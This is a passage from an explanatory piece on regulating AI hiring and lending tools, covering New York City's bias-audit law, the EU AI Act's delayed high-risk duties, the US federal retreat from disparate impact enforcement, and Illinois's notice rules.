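Supporters expected that once audits were published, applicants could avoid biased employers and federal officials could investigate bad ratios, and that employers would then demand fairer tools. The law has created a market for auditors and produced data that nobody had before. Critics reply that employers can choose whether to take part, and that those who publish honestly face greater legal risk than those who stay silent. The evidence so far favours the critics of this law, but it does not show that mandatory audits cannot work. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits in a standard format to a central public register. Requiring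 every employer to declare whether it uses hiring software would also remove much of the uncertainty about who has complied.

The city has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act is broader and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, as Euronews (2025) reported. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

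The duties were delayed partly because companies did not yet have the technical standards that would turn them into practical steps, as Danish Standards explains in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. New York's experience gives some support to this argument, since vague rules there led auditors to measure different things. But the delay also lets employers and lenders use these systems for another 16 months without the new duties, although existing discrimination law still applies.

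The amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias in certain cases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help developers who cannot test for discrimination because they have no record of people's race or other protected traits.

The US federal government has retreated from enforcing disparate impact liability. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to give this enforcement low priority, on the grounds that the liability pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. The EEOC has since voted to rescind its 0.8 guideline. Opponents can point out that disparate treatment is harder to prove when a model works through proxies, as Amazon's seems to have done.

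Neither step repeals the employment statute, so applicants can still sue, as Derek Mobley and others are suing Workday. But the retreat weakens New York City's law, which relied partly on employers' fear of a federal investigation.

Some states have added their own rules. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). Illinois does not require a bias audit. New York City does, but it sets no limit on the disparity the audit may reveal.
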